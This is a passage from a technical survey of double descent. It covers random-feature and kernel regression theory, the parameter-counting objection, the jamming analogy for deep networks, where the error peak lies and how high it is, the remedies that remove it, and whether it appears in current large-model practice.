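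The simplified formula, e = e_∞ + [(1 − s)σ_w² + σ²]·P/(N − P), contains both peaks. The factor P/(N − P) diverges at P = N, and e_∞, the error of ridge regression in D dimensions, has a bump near P = D if the penalty γ₀ is weak compared with the noise. The table gives the excess error with no added penalty for N = 10D, σ_w² = 1 and a noise variance of 5, five times the signal. The S-shaped function tanh is close to linear for typical inputs, with γ₀ ≈ 0.087.

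| Examples per dimension P/D | Excess error, tanh features | Excess error, ReLU features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 10 | infinite | infinite |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The tanh model's error peaks near P = D and again at P = N. With ReLU, whose built-in penalty is four times as strong, the linear peak flattens into a shoulder. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that a separate linear peak appears only when the noise is strong and the features are nearly linear. They acknowledge that the name "triple descent" overstates the number of descents, because the error usually does not fall before the first peak.

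Their explanation uses the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix. The linear parts of the features span at most D directions, and on their own they would have eigenvalues close to zero at P = D. The remainders span up to N directions and raise these eigenvalues, as a ridge penalty would. At P = N the remainders also have eigenvalues close to zero, and nothing raises them.

The two peaks also respond differently to remedies. Label noise alone causes the linear peak, so that peak disappears when the labels are clean. The nonlinear peak persists with clean labels because the random choice of the first layer also contributes to it. Averaging the predictions of ten models with different first layers weakened the nonlinear peak, and so did a ridge penalty. Neither did much to the linear peak, where γ₀ already acts as a penalty and a small extra one makes little difference. d'Ascoli and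 colleagues saw the same pattern in small trained networks on artificial data.

When the number of parameters N equals the input dimension D, the two peaks occur at the same load. A student that applies its weights directly to the inputs has no nonlinear remainders and no random first layer, so the peak that remains is the linear one, judged by its cause. It appears only if the labels are noisy or part of the teacher acts as noise.

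d'Ascoli and colleagues fixed P at 10D and increased N in a random-feature model with linear features. The error fell steadily, with no peak at N = P. However many weights such a model has, they act through only D independent combinations, too few to fit the noise on 10D examples. The coupled student peaks at N = P because D grows with N and reaches P at the same time. A nonlinear network peaks at N = P even when D is fixed. The early calculations therefore placed the peak correctly for nonlinear networks and identified the small eigenvalues that cause it, but they left out the contribution of the random first layer.

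### The limit of infinitely many features

As N goes to infinity at fixed D, ridge regression on random features becomes *kernel regression*. The student's predictions then depend on the data only through the kernel K(x, x′), the average of φ(θ·x)φ(θ·x′) over random θ, which measures how similar two inputs are. The peak at P = N moves to infinity with N, but the learning curve can still have other peaks.

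Canatar and colleagues calculated this curve with the replica method for any kernel and any distribution of inputs. They expand the kernel in *eigenfunctions*, patterns over the input space that are uncorrelated with one another, each with an eigenvalue η_ρ that states how strongly the kernel favours it. If w̄_ρ is the teacher's coefficient on pattern ρ, the excess error is

e = 1/(1 − g) · Σ_ρ η_ρ(κ²w̄_ρ² + σ²Pη_ρ)/(κ + Pη_ρ)²,

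where the effective penalty κ and the feedback g solve

κ = γ + Σ_ρ κη_ρ/(κ + Pη_ρ) and g = Σ_ρ Pη_ρ²/(κ + Pη_ρ)².

With N equal eigenvalues of 1/N, these equations become the formula for the coupled linear student. In general, the student learns on average a fraction Pη_ρ/(Pη_ρ + κ) of pattern ρ, so it learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. The number of parameters matters only through the number of patterns whose eigenvalues are large enough to take up some of the available examples.

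The theory also works on real images. Canatar and colleagues compared two tasks on handwritten digits, telling 0 from 1 and telling 8 from 9, and computed the eigenvalues and the teacher's coefficients from the data. The measured error curves closely followed the predicted ones. The two tasks had nearly the same eigenvalues, but the error fell much faster for 0 and 1 because more of the rule for telling them apart lies in the strongly favoured patterns. When Canatar and colleagues added label noise to digit and photograph tasks, the variance alone caused the error to peak as the number of examples grew.

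For kernels that depend only on the inputs' lengths and the angles between them, and inputs spread evenly in all directions, the eigenvalues come in groups. One group corresponds to the D linear functions of the input, the next to the roughly D²/2 quadratic ones, and so on. Canatar and colleagues show that learning proceeds group by group, and that at each stage the equations reduce to those of the coupled linear student, with the size of the group in place of N. The groups not yet learned act as a built-in penalty and, if the teacher depends on them, as noise. The coupled model's curve in α = P/N therefore describes one stage in the learning of an infinitely large model, where N is the number of functions being learned at that stage and need not equal the model's number of weights.

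### The objection about counting parameters

If the number of weights matters so little in the kernel limit, it may be a poor choice of axis in general. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue this in *A U-turn on Double Descent* for the original double descent paper's experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression, but do not extend the argument to deep networks. They claim that each curve in those experiments combines two different ways of adding parameters, and that the second descent starts at the switch from one to the other.

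The case is clearest for trees. The original experiment first added leaves to a single tree. A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, so the experiment then added parameters by averaging more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues repeated it with 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the two quantities separately. The error followed a U- or L-shaped curve as the number of leaves grew, and it fell throughout as the number of trees grew. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier. They found the same result for boosting, which trains trees one after another to correct the remaining errors. There, the original experiment had switched from adding rounds of boosting to adding independent models once the training error was nearly zero.

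In linear regression on random features, the experimenter makes no explicit switch between ways of adding parameters. Curth and colleagues prove that for N above P the minimum-norm student makes the same predictions as a two-step procedure. The procedure first builds P new features from the N old ones, without using the labels, by taking the directions along which the training inputs vary. It then fits P weights to these new features by ordinary least squares. Up to N = P, each additional feature adds a fitted weight. After that, the number of fitted weights stays at P, and further features only improve the set of directions. Fitting fewer than P directions while continuing to add raw features moves the peak, and alternating between the two can produce any number of peaks. When the curves are plotted against an effective number of parameters, which reflects how the model forms its predictions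 on new inputs, they are U-shaped again.

The exact formulas support this account. In the subset model, the student beyond the threshold always captures a fraction P/D of the signal, which is what fitting P directions gives, and it improves only by becoming less sensitive to noise. The movable peak is also consistent with the eigenvalue explanation, because the first directions one drops have the smallest eigenvalues and therefore amplify noise the most.

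The objection is a valid criticism of the tree and boosting curves, whose peaks are products of the experimental design. For linear regression, it only reinterprets the curve. The minimum-norm rule is the same for every N, and a practitioner who only adds random features will see the error rise, peak and fall. The objection does show that this curve is not evidence that greater complexity can cure overfitting, because beyond the peak the model becomes simpler in the sense that matters for its predictions. Mei and Montanari likewise found that the penalty term, which grows with the squared length of the weights, rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, and they suggested it as a measure of complexity.

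Wilson reaches a compatible view by a different argument. Wilson argues that larger models in the second descent fit the training data equally well but can be more compressible, meaning that their solutions can be described more briefly. In Wilson's linear example, each feature is the label plus independent noise, so a larger model has more noisy copies of the label to average. Unlike bounds based on the number of weights, error bounds that account for compressibility can follow the second descent.

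### Letting the first layer move

Random features freeze the first layer, whereas real networks train it. One regime of training stays within reach of the same mathematics. If a network is very wide, its weights may need to move only slightly from their random starting values to fit the data. The output is then nearly linear in the changes, as Hastie and colleagues explain:

f(x; θ₀ + β) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + β·∇f(x; θ₀).

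Training amounts to linear regression on the features ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each weight, and N is now the number of weights in all layers. Physicists call this *lazy training*. In the limit of infinite width, it becomes kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, and Canatar and colleagues' formula applies. They used a kernel of this type in their test on digits.

d'Ascoli and colleagues describe a calculation by Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington for a two-layer network in this regime. The error peaks twice as the width grows. One peak is associated with the second-layer weights, whose number is proportional to D, and the other with the first-layer weights, whose number is proportional to D². Both are nonlinear peaks in d'Ascoli's sense, and this time they appear as the model grows while the data stay fixed.

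Lazy training keeps the main weakness of random features, which is that they do not adapt to the task. Suppose a label depends on the product of two of 100 input components. According to results that Mei and Montanari cite, a random-feature model can learn such a rule only if the numbers of features and examples both grow about as fast as D², which is 10,000 here. The model cannot favour the two relevant components, so it has to cover all 4,950 possible products. A network that moves its first layer far enough can turn its features towards those two components, but its features then depend on the labels, contrary to what the formulas above assume.

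## How the curves of deep networks differ

The formulas for linear and random-feature models do not apply directly to deep networks, because a deep network's output is not linear in its weights and training changes its features. Experiments can still show how the network's error depends on its size.

In an early comparison, Advani and Saxe (2017) trained a two-layer student network on labels from a teacher network of similar design. The teacher fixes the inputs, so the student grows by adding hidden neurons, which increases the number of parameters N without changing the input dimension D. The final test error had a sharp peak, which disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2019), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, describe these simulations as the natural predecessor of their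 own work on deeper networks and real images.

### Widening a network with fixed inputs

Spigler and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. They reduced each image to D = 10 numbers, the combinations of pixels that vary most from image to image, and report that this barely reduces performance. The reduction keeps the first layer from holding most of the weights. With ten inputs, a network with five hidden layers of 60 neurons has about 15,000 parameters, 4% of them in the first layer. With all 784 pixels as inputs, it would have about 62,000, three quarters of them in the first layer.

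The loss for an example with label y = ±1 and network output f(x) was

½ max(0, 1 − y f(x))².

This is a squared hinge loss. It is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, so training can reach exactly zero loss and stop.

They then varied the width of the five hidden layers while keeping the training set fixed. As the number of parameters N grew, the final test error fell, rose to a cusp and fell again. The cusp lay at N*, the smallest number of parameters with which training reached zero loss. They repeated the experiment with three training-set sizes, and the cusps lined up when plotted against N/N*. Networks with far fewer or far more than N* parameters ended training with a test error close to the lowest they had reached, but those near N* ended with a much higher error than they had reached earlier. Networks of other depths showed the same trends.

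Beyond N*, the error kept falling slowly. Spigler and colleagues contrast this with the perceptron, whose error rises with N when N is large. The perceptron's error rises because each new weight comes with a new input and a new unknown, as in the coupled linear model. Random-feature models, which train only one layer, also improve with size when D is fixed, so depth does not explain the difference.

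### The jamming analogy

Particles that repel on contact can all fit without overlapping up to a critical density. Above it, some must overlap and the packing becomes rigid, a change physicists call the *jamming transition*. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, mapped this problem onto training a network. The particles' positions correspond to the weights, pairs of particles to training examples, and density to P/N. Two particles that overlap by Δ add ½Δ² to the energy, just as an example whose output falls short of the margin by Δ adds ½Δ² to the loss.

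The analogy gives an upper limit on N*. Suppose that training gets stuck at a minimum where N_Δ examples still fall short. Apart from a constant factor, the curvature of the loss there is

Σ ∇Δ_μ ∇Δ_μᵀ + Σ Δ_μ ∇∇Δ_μ,

where both sums run over the unfitted examples and the derivatives are with respect to the weights. The first matrix is the one that Krogh and Hertz used in their argument about nonlinear networks, restricted to these examples. It has no negative eigenvalues and is flat in at least N − N_Δ directions. The second matrix comes from the network's nonlinearity and vanishes in linear regression. It curves downwards in a fraction C₀ of the N directions.

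At a minimum the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction, so no direction can be flat for the first matrix and curve downwards for the second. But a space of N − N_Δ dimensions and a space of C₀N dimensions must share a direction if the two numbers add up to more than N. A minimum with positive loss therefore requires

N_Δ ≥ C₀N.

Since N_Δ cannot exceed P, no such minimum exists when N is greater than P/C₀. Large networks have too few unfitted examples to hold the weights in place, so they do not get stuck. The transition must therefore lie at N* ≤ P/C₀.

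For networks of rectified-linear units (ReLU), C₀ is ½ according to a non-rigorous symmetry argument, and measurements agree. However, ReLU has a kink at zero, and the resulting kinks in the loss can hold the weights in place even where the curvature is negative. Geiger and colleagues found kinks along 21 to 25% of the directions, which leaves at least a quarter of N in the inequality. Hence

N* ≤ 4P.

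The smooth function tanh has no kinks. Its measured C₀ of about 0.43 gives a limit of about 2.3P.

The bound, which combines theory with measurement, is loose. Networks with about 8,000 parameters, trained on random labels, reached zero loss at 2.8 examples per parameter but not at 2.9, so N* is about 0.35P, one-eleventh of the bound. By comparison, a perceptron can fit random labels on at most two examples per weight.

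In deep networks, the number of unfitted examples per parameter jumped from zero to about 0.75 at the transition. For a linear student with noisy labels, it jumps from zero to one, because the student fits every label at P = N but misses all of them slightly when there are a few more examples. Spheres also jam with one contact per degree of freedom. Deep networks are more like ellipses, which jam with fewer.

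### Where the peak lies

In linear regression and random-feature regression, the peak lies at N = P for any labels. In deep networks with the hinge loss, its position N* depends on the labels, so counting parameters and examples is not enough to locate it. For random labels, Geiger and colleagues found that N* grows in proportion to P and hardly depends on network depth or input dimension. For digit images, Spigler and colleagues found that N* is much smaller and grows more slowly than P. They could not rule out that it levels off, in which case a network of fixed size could fit any number of digits.

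As with logistic loss in linear classifiers, the threshold moves because the loss requires only that each example be classified correctly by a margin. A network that has learned the rule already meets that margin on most new examples, whereas under squared error every example adds an equation the network must satisfy.

If the network has K outputs, such as one for each class, an example imposes K equations. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, found that with squared error the test loss peaks near

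N = KP,

a position that Belkin and colleagues had briefly noted. For ten classes and 50,000 images, the peak would lie near 500,000 parameters. Singh and colleagues explain the position by the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With few parameters, N limits the rank, and with many parameters, KP does. Duplicated examples or redundant weights lower the rank and so move the peak.

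With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the measured test loss peaked near N = P. Counting independent outputs suggests a threshold at N = (K − 1)P instead, because the network turns its K outputs into probabilities that add up to one, which leaves K − 1 independent numbers per example. Singh and colleagues observe that the Hessian goes to zero as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, so its usual rank no longer determines the threshold. They do not explain why training reaches such points near N = P.

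In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) replace the parameter count with the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure, which is the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They hypothesize that the test error behaves unusually when this number is close to P. Longer training increases the effective complexity. Wrong labels and data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images, reduce it by making the data harder to fit. In their experiments, both moved the peak to larger networks.

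More data also moved the peak to larger networks, which can bring a network of fixed size closer to it. For some transformers, the type of network used in current language models, training on 18,000 translated sentences gave worse predictions than training on 4,000. The effect was milder in convolutional image networks, where four times as much data brought no improvement for a range of widths.

The hypothesis covers more cases than any formula in N and P, but it predicts less. A researcher has to train the network to find its effective complexity, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose how small "nearly zero" should be. They also have no formula for the width of the critical region.

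### How high the peak is

Unpenalised linear regression has an infinite peak in squared error whenever the labels are noisy, and random-feature regression has one even when they are clean. Measured peaks in deep networks are finite, and some networks have none. Nakkiran and colleagues trained families of networks of increasing width, usually for much longer than practitioners would. Some of the training images had random wrong labels. The table gives results for plain convolutional networks (CNNs), ResNets, which add shortcuts between layers, and transformers. SGD is gradient descent on small random batches, and Adam is a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

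| Task | Network and training method | Wrong labels | Peak as width grows | Peak during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CNN, SGD | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, SGD | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | CNN, Adam | none | yes | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, Adam | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, Adam | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | CNN, SGD | none | yes | no |
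| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Adam | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Adam | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | none | yes | no |

Where no peak appeared on CIFAR-10, the test error often levelled off around the threshold before falling again. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) likewise found that label noise strengthens the peak and that deep networks do not always show a peak at the threshold.

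Deep networks can show a peak even when all the labels are correct, and so can the solvable models. The part of the teacher that a linear student cannot express acts as noise for that student, and Nakkiran and colleagues believe the same is true of deep networks. In their thought experiment, a fixed, reversible rule scrambles some labels in a way that looks random to the network. The best possible classifier would lose no accuracy, because it could undo the scrambling, but the network would show the same peak as with truly random labels. On this view, networks show a peak on CIFAR-100 with correct labels because telling 100 classes apart is harder for them than telling ten apart.

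The mechanism also resembles the one in linear regression. Singh and colleagues derived a lower bound on the test loss that is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian. They computed all the eigenvalues for small networks with one or two hidden layers, trained with squared error on a reduced version of the digit task. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue fell towards zero where the test loss peaked. The proof that the bound diverges applies to networks with a single output and assumes that training does not change the relevant eigenvalues too much. The direct check was limited to small networks because the computation needed to find the eigenvalues grows as N³.

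For the hinge loss, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trace the peak to the size of the network's output. Just above N*, a network with outputs of ordinary size can classify every training example correctly, but only with a small margin, proportional to N − N*. To reach the required margin of 1, training has to scale up the outputs by a factor of about

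1/(N − N*).

Gardner's perceptron has the same property, since its widest margin shrinks in proportion to the distance from the capacity. In the experiments, the mean squared output grew roughly as 1/(N − N*)², which is steeper than the linear student, whose squared weight length grows as 1/|1 − α|. Scaling the output alone changes no classifications, but the differences between networks with different random starting weights also peaked at N*, and these do shift the boundary between the classes.

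Training for a limited time keeps the measured peak finite by limiting how far the outputs grow. The peak in the error rate is also bounded because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, whereas squared error and cross-entropy loss have no upper limit. In Singh and colleagues' runs with cross-entropy, the test loss rose steeply near N = P, while the error rate showed only a slight peak. How pronounced double descent looks therefore depends partly on whether a researcher plots the loss or the error rate.

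### Why the error keeps falling beyond the peak

Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, compute different functions. Geiger and colleagues attribute the slow fall in test error beyond N* to the shrinking of these differences. In very wide networks, they argue, training is nearly lazy, and the tangent kernel at the start determines what the network learns. This kernel is a sum of contributions from neurons with random weights, so its relative fluctuations are of order 1/√m when each hidden layer has m neurons. At fixed depth, N grows as m², so these fluctuations are of order N^(−1/4), and they cause fluctuations of the same order in the trained output.

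A fluctuation in the output shifts the boundary between the classes. To first order, shifts in opposite directions change the error by opposite amounts and cancel on average. What remains is proportional to the square of the shift, and so the error approaches its limit as

E_N − E_∞ ≈ B N^(−1/2),

where E_N is the error rate with N parameters and B is a constant.

For 10,000 digit images and five hidden layers, they fitted this form with a correction proportional to N^(−3/4). The fitted error rate falls from 6.6% at 100,000 parameters to 5.9% at a million, and approaches 5.4% as more are added. When they isolated the part of the error due to fluctuations and fitted the exponent as well, they got −0.42 instead of the predicted −0.5. The data are consistent with the theory but do not determine the exponent precisely.

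In terms of the width m, N^(−1/2) is 1/m. The random-feature model depends on width in the same way, because it has one trained weight per hidden neuron and the factor P/(N − P) falls as 1/N. In both cases, a wider network averages over more randomly initialised neurons.

If random differences between networks cause the excess error, averaging the outputs of several networks should remove most of it. Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 networks at each size and found that the error was nearly flat beyond N*. Most of the benefit of a larger network in this experiment therefore came from lower variance, which averaging several smaller networks could also achieve.

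They found the same on CIFAR-10 with networks of three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The transition occurred at about 24 to 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters per layer classified 67 to 72% of the test images correctly, and the widest ones reached about 77.5%. Averaging 20 networks with 64 filters per layer gave 80.7%. Since the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the number of filters, these 20 networks together had about a twentieth as many weights as one network with 1,280 filters per layer.

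The averaged networks did slightly better just beyond N* than at very large widths. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this is because the tangent kernel changes more during training in narrower networks, which lets them adapt their features to the task.

Test error does not always keep falling beyond the peak. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) found that in transformers trained from scratch with heavy label noise, the error rises again in the widest models, which an earlier study had called a "final ascent". Comparable ResNets showed no such rise. The rise in transformers is evidence against the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues that adding complexity well beyond the threshold always lowers test error. The coupled linear model also has a final rise, but the explanation for it does not apply to transformers, since widening a transformer adds nothing to the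 data.

### What removes the peak

Early stopping removed the cusp in the experiments of Spigler and colleagues. The lowest error each network reached during training fell steadily as N grew. Early stopping helped most near N*, and the researchers expect its benefit to fade in very large networks. The linear student behaves similarly, since stopping its training at the right time works almost as well as the best ridge penalty.

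Nakkiran and colleagues found that early stopping usually removed the peak. This fits their hypothesis, because if training stops before the network fits its data, the network never reaches the threshold. But ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels still had a peak with optimal early stopping, and Nakkiran and colleagues leave this as an open question. They never saw more data increase the error of optimally stopped networks.

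With wrong labels, training for much longer can also help. In a medium-sized ResNet that could barely fit its data, the error fell and then rose, so stopping early was best. In a large ResNet, the error fell, rose and fell again, and with 10% wrong labels it could end below its first minimum. The coupled linear student never recovers in this way. Its expected error along every eigenvector starts to rise no later than time σ_w²/σ², the signal-to-noise ratio, so after that the total error can only rise.

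Weight decay has to be strong enough to suppress the peak. In one set of runs with 20% wrong labels and weight decay, Nakkiran and colleagues still found peaks, both as they varied width and as they varied training time. The peak largely disappeared in later experiments that tuned weight decay for each width.

Averaging over several networks also lowers the peak. It helped most near the threshold in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments. Geiger and colleagues warn, however, that very close to N* the networks differ too much for averaging a moderate number of them to cancel the differences.

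### Does the peak appear in current practice?

The experiments that show the clearest peaks use small data sets, many passes over the data and deliberately wrong labels. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, states that the peak appears "when not using early stopping or regularization". Practitioners often use one or both.

For large models, the main evidence comes from scaling studies, which measure how test loss changes with model size, data and computation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in the scaling studies of language models from 2020 and 2022, or in a 2022 study of image transformers. It suggests early stopping and stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons.

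A further reason applies to language models. Wilson notes that many of them are not overparametrised, since they do not have more parameters than training examples. A model that never comes close to fitting all its training text stays below the threshold, where both the textbook picture and the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues allow the error to fall with size. The smooth scaling curves do not reach the threshold, so they are evidence neither against a peak there nor for a second descent.

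Training on a small data set can reach the threshold even when the model is large. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* studies low-rank adaptation, a common way of adapting a trained model to a new task. The method freezes the original weight matrices and adds to each one a trainable product of two thin matrices, whose rank sets the number of trainable parameters. As the rank grew, the error peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell again. So the peak still occurs with current architectures and methods when the training set is small enough for the trainable parameters to fit it and noisy enough that fitting it raises the error. There is no comparable sign of the peak in the pretraining of large language models.

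### How much remains unexplained

Wilson argues that double descent is neither mysterious nor unique to deep networks. Once many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, the training loss no longer determines which one training finds. As the network grows, *flat* solutions, whose weights can change considerably without spoiling the fit, make up a larger share of these settings, and training becomes more likely to find one. Flat solutions also tend to be more compressible.

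To measure this, Wilson uses the *effective dimensionality* of the Hessian,

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c),

where the λᵢ are its eigenvalues and c is a positive constant. Directions with λᵢ much larger than c count as one and flat directions as nearly zero, so the sum is roughly the number of parameter combinations that the data determine. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, it rose with width up to the threshold and then fell together with the test loss. Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until they happened on a set with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised competitively with trained ones, which suggests that the abundance of good solutions matters more than the details of gradient descent.

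Error bounds based on compressibility give the argument formal support. One guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error rate below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. But computing the bound requires the trained network, so it can confirm afterwards that a large network has found a simple solution, but not predict the size at which the error will peak. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks favour compressible solutions more strongly.

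Huang and Deng write in their review that a complete theory of double descent in nonlinear deep networks "remains elusive", although they find the analogy with phase transitions useful. Below the threshold no weights fit the data, at the threshold the first solutions appear, and beyond it they typically form a large connected region. For some nonlinear networks, recent proofs show how the number of examples and the signal-to-noise ratio determine whether fitting noise is harmful. Theorists still lack a quantitative account of networks of realistic width, which fall between lazy training and full feature learning, and of data with the structure of real images or text.

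These positions are compatible because they concern different questions. Wilson's examples show that explaining a peak followed by a second descent requires no principle specific to deep learning. Huang and Deng ask for a theory that predicts the curve of a given network on given data. The formula of Canatar and colleagues already does this for kernel regression. For networks that train all their layers, even the position of the peak on digit images is known only from measurement, and Spigler and colleagues leave predicting it to future work.
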